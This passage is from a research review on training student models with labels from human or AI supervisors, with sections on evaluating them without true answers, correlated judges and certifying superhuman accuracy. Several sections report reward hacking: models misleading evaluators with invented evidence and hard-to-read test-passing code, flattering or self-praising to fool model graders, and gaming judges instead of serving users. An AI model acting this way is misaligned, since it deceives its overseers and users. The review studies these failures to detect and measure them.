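The share of correct outputs barely changed. On the questions, the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent about as much time as before on the questions and slightly more on the programs, so they hadn't become careless.

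Rewarding correctness instead made the models more accurate, and their mistakes misled people much less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The answer key for the questions came from three to five people with no time limit, so training on quick approval moved the models away from what careful people would endorse.

### Training on a model's approval

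A student model trained on another model's grades learns to produce whatever that model scores too highly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained students on medical and science questions. One model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and three leading models later checked the grades.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the student's reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the student trained with GPT-4o-mini eventually lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

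Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a criterion, in similar proportions. Better grading also can't fix a list of criteria that leaves out important qualities. Even when a stronger grader was used in training, judges who didn't use the criteria preferred the original model to the trained one. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

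A student can also learn to fool judges that had no part in its training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a large one, then trained students on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the students earned nearly full marks from them while the large judge's ratings fell. Students trained on small judges that reasoned first got high ratings from the large judge too.

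The researchers then read more than 100 replies from one of these highly rated students and found that it was exploiting the judges instead of doing what users had asked. The student still outscored all but one of the models listed for comparison on a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1. Testing the judges in advance wouldn't have revealed the problem. One judge that didn't reason agreed with the large judge slightly more than one that did (0.88 compared with 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the non-reasoning judge's students did much worse under the large judge.

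Developers can repair some of these weaknesses once they notice them. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), early students learned to praise their own answers, which misled the grader. Training the grader further raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, and adding two criteria that checked for such tricks stopped them in these experiments. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the ways students exploit model graders, so replacing people with a model doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to flatter.

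The evidence on human approval is stronger in one respect, because Wen, Zhong and colleagues used real evaluators and answer keys that didn't come from a model. But it comes from small models from 2024 and people working under tight time limits. The evidence on model approval is newer and covers more kinds of judge, but it relies mostly on other models to decide which answers are good, and Liu, Yu and colleagues showed that students can fool those models too. The two kinds of training also overlap. Asking people to rate every output would cost too much, so training on human approval usually means training on a reward model that imitates it, and the student can exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as the people's. None of these studies trained the same student on both human and model approval and compared the results with careful human judgement, so they don't show which kind of judge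 does less harm.

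## How to study the outcomes when people cannot check the answers

Developers have the most to gain from a superhuman supervisor on tasks that people often get wrong, but human labels are a poor answer key for those tasks. In the invented example with 1,000 items, the humans were right on 600 and the model on 800. If the items are yes-or-no questions, the two give the same answer on 640 of them, including the 120 they both get wrong. The model therefore scores 64% against the human labels, while a perfect labeller would score only 60%.

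If a model's labels are the answer key, a student model that copies them, errors included, gets a perfect score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a code-quality benchmark with 54 items. People supplied the reference scores for 15 items and a model calibrated to those people supplied the other 39, so most of the benchmark measures agreement with a model.

### What unlabelled data can't show

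In 2023, Burns and colleagues listed as an open question whether researchers could estimate a student's errors without any labels. Li and Cai answer it for linear students using worlds A and B from earlier, which the developer cannot tell apart.

Each item has three features, u, z and v, and a fair coin sets each of them to +1 or −1. The supervisor labels every item 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The worlds differ only in the correct answer:

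| | Correct answer | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| World B | −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In world A, the supervisor's label minus the correct answer is 1.5u + z, which has an average square of 1.5² + 1², or 3.25. The student's error also contains −v, which adds 1 to the average square. So the student is worse than its supervisor in world A and better in world B.

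The inputs, the labels and the trained student are the same in both worlds, so any procedure that doesn't use the true answers must conclude "the student improved" with the same probability, p, in each. The procedure is wrong with probability p in world A and 1 − p in world B, so its chance of error is at least one half in one of them. Adding unlabelled items or using a different kind of student would not help, because changing only the correct answers never changes anything the developer can observe.

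A few true answers can make a large difference. In this example, one true answer for a case where v is 1 is enough to tell the two worlds apart, because the correct answer is positive in world A and negative in world B. Real developers face more than two possibilities, and their true answers contain noise. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 true labels gave a 90% chance of getting every verdict right when all the supervisors involved the same statistical question. When each supervisor involved a separate question, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256 supervisors.

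Calibration is also hard to check without true answers. A student that gives every answer 90% confidence may be right 90% of the time or hardly ever, and its confidence scores are the same in both cases. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that without true answers, an estimate of the calibration error can be off by 0.5 in the worst case, no matter how capable the model making the estimate is.

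Calibration also takes more true answers to measure than accuracy does. Let ε be the student's error rate and n the number of test questions with true answers. If the gap between confidence and accuracy changes only gradually as confidence rises, the smallest difference in calibration error that a test can detect is roughly:

(ε / n)^(1/3)

For 14,042 questions and an error rate of 15%, the formula gives 0.022, while the same test can detect differences in accuracy of about 0.006. For 198 questions and an error rate of 50%, it gives 0.136, which is larger than many of the calibration differences that researchers report. These figures are only rough because the formula leaves out a constant factor. Wang also found that testers learn more from each true answer if they choose which confidence levels to test. With 2,000 questions chosen this way, the estimates for three models were off by less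 than 0.01.

### Why agreement is a poor substitute

If several models from different developers give the same answer, it is tempting to treat that answer as true. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. The majority view of 100 people served as the standard. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, their votes contain as much information as this number of independent votes:

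effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In some of the remaining 9% of cases, the human majority may have been wrong, which the study couldn't detect.

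Models can also agree where there is no reliable answer. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had people and models sort astronomy questions into categories and measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people reached only 0.17, but two leading models from different developers reached 0.60 and gave the same label to 67 of 90 items. The researchers concluded that the categories were too vague and needed redesigning. If they had looked only at the two models, they might have thought the labels were fairly reliable.

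A student's agreement with its own supervisor is even less informative. In *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation*, two students scored well against their own supervisors' labels but not against human annotation. One student's supervisor was a rule that always gave the centre of another person's face as the gaze target. The researchers had added the rule because a vision-language model copied that point in 93.4% of test cases when its prompt contained it. The student learned the rule easily, so it scored well against the rule's labels, but on the test clips it was no more accurate than always guessing the centre of the picture, and the other student was less accurate than that.

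The gaze study also compared ten sources of labels with human annotation on ten randomly chosen video clips, equivalent to about 1.3% of the training data. In 95% of random draws, this was enough to identify the two best supervisors before any student was trained. Using a detector's confidence scores to choose which labels to replace with human annotation was less effective. Replacing the least confident labels left a larger error (0.134) than replacing the same number at random (0.118).

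However, the study's answer key was made by human annotators. The student trained on one specialist model's labels had an error of 0.187, compared with 0.196 for the student trained on human annotation. The specialist may have been better than the annotators, or its labels may have been easier to learn, and an answer key made by people can't show which.

### Where independent answers come from

Each of the following sources can supply answers that depend on neither the human labellers nor the model:

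| Source of truth | Example | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the author reported | A blogger's own gender | Authors may misreport, and they can supply only facts they know |
| Outcomes that arrive later | Whether a complaint ended in a payment | Delay, luck, and decisions that affect the outcome |
| Proof checkers | A proof written in a formal language | The formal statement may differ from the intended question |
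| Solved games | Chess endgames with few pieces | Simple positions may not resemble whole games |
| Physical measurement | A biopsy | Cost, measurement error, and gaps in what people measure |
| Constructed items | An image with a known number of blue shapes | Artificial items may be unlike real ones |

For many practical tasks, the outcome eventually becomes known, but a model may have read about an old outcome during pretraining. The safest test therefore uses outcomes that occurred after the training cutoff of every model being compared. The labels can also change the outcome. If a hospital treats every patient whose scan the model labels "high risk", some will recover because of the treatment, and their correct labels will look wrong.

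Physical measurements often cover an unrepresentative set of items. Doctors usually order a biopsy only when a scan looks suspicious, so an answer key drawn from hospital records would contain few of the tumours that both the radiologist and the model missed. This would make both supervisors look more accurate than they are. Measuring a random sample avoids the problem, but a hospital can't ethically perform biopsies on patients whose scans look normal, so it may have to wait to see which of them fall ill.

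Whether an answer can be checked exactly can depend on its form. A program can verify a formal proof, but a proof in ordinary language usually needs a person or a trained model to check it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeekMath V2, in which a model grades such proofs for correctness, completeness and rigour. This kind of grader makes errors, which the student model may learn to exploit.

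In solved games, the experimenter has to keep the table of solutions away from the supervisor, because a supervisor that looks up the right move makes no errors for the student to inherit.

Preferences have no external truth to check against, but researchers can test a method on an invented population whose preferences they already know. *AllotNet* (2026) studies how people decide who should receive humanitarian aid. The researchers first invented a population with known moral types and built-in biases, generated its choices, and tested whether their model could recover the hidden values from those choices alone. A similar test could show whether a supervisor's labels preserve a minority's preferences. Success would prove only that the method works on people like the invented ones.

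### Certifying that a model is better than people

Researchers have to show that a supervisor is superhuman before studying how it affects its student. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) presents a method for showing this using only human labels, provided that two assumptions hold.

The method starts with an upper limit on human accuracy. Suppose people are right a share a of the time, and that one person being right never makes another less likely to be right. Two people are then both right at least a² of the time, and two right answers always match. Their rate of agreement is therefore at least a², which gives:

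average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two people)

If two annotators agree on 64% of items, for example, their average accuracy is at most 80%.

The next step is to find a lower limit on the model's accuracy. The rate at which the model matches the pooled human label, such as a majority vote, is a lower limit if the model gives the right answer at least as often as it repeats the mistake on items where the pooled label is wrong. Shared mistakes that the comparison counts as right are then no more common than right answers that it counts as wrong. Under this condition, a model that matches the pooled label on 85% of items is right at least 85% of the time, which is above the 80% limit for people.

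Xu and colleagues applied the method to a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated the human limit at 87.9%, and a 2020 model matched the pooled labels 91.9% of the time. Under the method's assumptions, they were more than 99.9% confident that the model beat the average annotator. The best model also passed the human limit at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but they were only 62% confident in that result. No model passed the limit when the task used five grades of sentiment.

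The method can fail in both directions. Consider 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which people always answer 700 correctly. The other 300 involve a popular misconception, and each person gets them wrong 60% of the time. People are then right 82% of the time on average, and two people agree on 85.6% of the questions, so the method's upper limit on human accuracy is 92.5%. A model that always predicts the majority view of a large panel matches the pooled label on every question, so the method would rate it as superhuman. But the model is right only 70% of the time, because it repeats the misconception on all 300 questions. A student trained on many human labels could easily behave like this.

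The method can also fail to certify a model that is better than people. In the blog experiment, GPT-4o's student was right 77% of the time and people 60%. If the people's errors were independent, the human limit would be about 72%. A majority vote of five people would be right about 68% of the time, and the student would match it on only about 60% of the pairs, far below the limit. Certifying the student would take around 50 independent annotators per pair. Certification is therefore hardest where people are least accurate, which is where developers most need it.

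A certificate also compares the model only with the average annotator, not with a panel or the best individual, so it covers only the weakest sense of "superhuman". *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends that researchers report how many annotators they hired, how they trained them, and whether the human score is an individual average or a majority vote. It also recommends publishing each annotator's labels so that others can recalculate the score.

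Xu and colleagues advise collecting some true answers to check their assumptions, but a developer could use true answers to compare the model with people more directly. Where people and the model give the same label, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements affect which is more accurate. In the invented example at the start, they disagree on 360 of the 1,000 items, and the model is right on 78% of those. Checking 100 randomly chosen disagreements would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is enough to show that the model is the better labeller. The developer should also check a random sample of the items on which they agree, because checking disagreements would not find the 120 errors they share.

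### An experiment in eight steps

The following design measures what changes when a model replaces human labellers, on any task with an independent answer key:

1. Test both supervisors on a random sample of items with true answers. Record how long the people had and what tools they used.
2. Have both supervisors label the same training items, with the same number of labels per item and in the same form.
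3. Train copies of one student on the human labels, the model's labels and the true answers, with the same starting weights and recipe. Decide when to stop training by a rule that needs no true answers, since a developer wouldn't have them.
4. Train further copies on true answers with random errors added, once at the model's error rate and once at the human one. Train another copy on completely random labels.
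5. Repeat the comparison with several dataset sizes, and then with equal budgets.
6. Repeat it with students that are weaker than, equal to and stronger than the supervising model, and with supervisors from several model families.
7. Repeat every arm with different random seeds and samples of training items.
8. Score all the students on the same unseen items for accuracy, calibration and error inheritance, always against the true answers.

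The random errors in step 4 separate the number of errors from their pattern. As before, H, M and T are the accuracies of the students trained on human labels, the model's labels and true answers. If R is the accuracy with random errors at the model's error rate, then:

T − M = (T − R) + (R − M)

In the earlier example of error inheritance, the student reached 88% accuracy when trained on true answers and 82% when trained on its supervisor's labels. If training on labels with random errors at the same rate gave 87%, one point of the loss would come from the number of errors and five from their pattern. The random errors should affect each class as often as the supervisor's do, because errors that fall mostly on one class do more harm.

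Wen and colleagues ran a control of this kind on labels a model had produced for itself. They made a second set of labels with the same accuracy but random errors, and gave the model each set as examples in its prompt. The model did substantially better with its own labels, so it wasn't ignoring label errors. By contrast, Burns and colleagues found that a weaker supervisor's systematic errors did more harm than random ones. The two results are compatible, because a model's own errors don't lead it away from answers it would already give, and a prompt may hold too few examples for random errors to average out.

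The arm with completely random labels shows how much the student gains just from seeing the type of question and the form of the answer. Without this arm, researchers could credit a supervisor with teaching a skill that the student already had. If the supervisors give probabilities, another arm should use only their most probable answers. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* points out that earlier studies of human soft labels didn't separate the benefit of the probabilities from that of a more accurate top answer.

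Comparing equal numbers of human and model labels measures the quality of the labels, while comparing them at equal budgets measures what the developer would get by switching to model labels, including any benefit from having more data. For example, if a human label costs $1 and a model label costs one cent, a budget of $2,000 buys 2,000 human labels or 200,000 model labels.

Supervisors from different families should have similar accuracy, or researchers won't be able to separate the effect of the family from the effect of the error rate. At least one supervisor should share the student's base model, because hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base. When a supervisor remains better than any student, the performance gap recovered isn't useful, so researchers have to rely on M − H and error inheritance.

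The size of the test matters as much as the number of training runs. If exactly one of two students is right on 10% of the items, a test of 2,000 items measures the difference in their accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points. Measuring error inheritance requires a larger test, because only the items the supervisor got wrong count. A supervisor that is wrong 5% of the time makes about 100 errors on those 2,000 items, so the share that one student repeats is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. More accurate supervisors are harder to study because they make fewer errors on a test of the same size.

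Related items, such as frames from the same video clip, need care. The gaze study also tested whether some of its models could predict where a person would look next. For looks at objects, 50 of 72 runs showed an improvement when the researchers chose the best design on the test data and treated every frame as independent. The number fell to 28 when they chose the design on separate clips and treated each clip as one unit.

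A planted error can show whether the measurements work. The experimenter could make a copy of the supervisor's labels in which every label for scans from one older machine is wrong, then train a student on it. If the test for error inheritance finds nothing, it isn't sensitive enough to find subtler errors in the real labels.

### What each result would mean

Each row of the table assumes that the difference is larger than the variation between runs.

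| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| M is higher than H with equal numbers of labels | The model's labels are better for training this student |
| M is higher than H only with equal budgets | The benefit comes from cheap labels, not better ones |
| M is higher on small datasets and H on large ones | Human errors are mostly random, and the model's are more systematic |
| M is well below R | The pattern of the model's errors does extra harm |
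| M is close to R, and both are below T | The model's errors act mainly as noise, so more data should help |
| H, M and T are all about equal | The student's own ability or prior knowledge limits it, so the task can't rank the supervisors |
| M is higher than H, but calibration is worse | The switch improves answers but makes confidence less useful until someone corrects it |
| The students trained on the model's labels and on true answers repeat the supervisor's errors equally often | The models share a weakness, and the labels didn't cause it |

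Some combinations of rows matter more than any single row. If M is higher than H but error inheritance is also high, the developer gets a better student, but the inherited errors become a problem when that student labels data for its successor. If inheritance is high only when the supervisor and student share a base model, using a supervisor from a different model family may help. If inheritance is high for every family, the labels probably contain a pattern that any capable student can learn.

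### From narrow tasks to broadly superhuman supervisors

The tasks with the most reliable answer keys may be unlike those on which developers most need help. A chess engine is superhuman at a game with fixed rules and a clear result, but a broadly superhuman supervisor might grade research plans or legal arguments, where nobody can look up the answer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its results, which come from tasks with public benchmarks or automated tests, may not extend to open-ended research.

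Canavan and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, studied how much convenient benchmarks can mislead. They tested ways of getting true answers from a model without human labels for the task. Some methods used no labels, and others used true labels from a much easier task, such as comparing two numbers. They also built datasets with difficulties that ordinary benchmarks lack.

In some datasets, another feature stood out more than truth, and more noticeable distractions reduced accuracy more. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. They usually lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense.

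In other datasets, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe sequences of computer commands. The task was to rank malicious sequences as more suspicious than safe ones. Only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. It had learned from the easy number task, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with a large Llama model but only 0.67 with a small one.

The last dataset mixed mathematics with political claims that have no factual answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics, but the methods were often about as confident on both. In a blog post about the tests, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe one method that ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

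No method performed reliably well on any of these problems. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from the easy task to an unsupervised method, helped only in some cases. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because developers would use these methods when they had no true answers to test them against.

These tests don't show that training on a superhuman supervisor's labels would fail in the same way. They didn't include a separate supervisor, fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and some of the datasets were artificial. But developers of a supervising model also have to get it to report what is true, and they may use similar methods. If the supervisor labels legal claims by their political leaning instead of their truth, or confidently answers questions that have no answer, the student will learn from those labels. Experimenters could therefore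 build these difficulties into the eight-step design and use the true answers to detect the harm to the student.

Researchers could also test transfer directly by sorting questions by difficulty, running the experiment on the easier ones, and predicting M − H and error inheritance for the hardest. They would record those predictions before anyone knows the answers, and later outcomes and measurements would show how far off the predictions were. This test would not cover a supervisor that behaves differently when it can tell that nobody will check its labels. Canavan and colleagues explicitly exclude models that deliberately interfere with such methods, and an experiment whose items all have known answers could also miss that behaviour.
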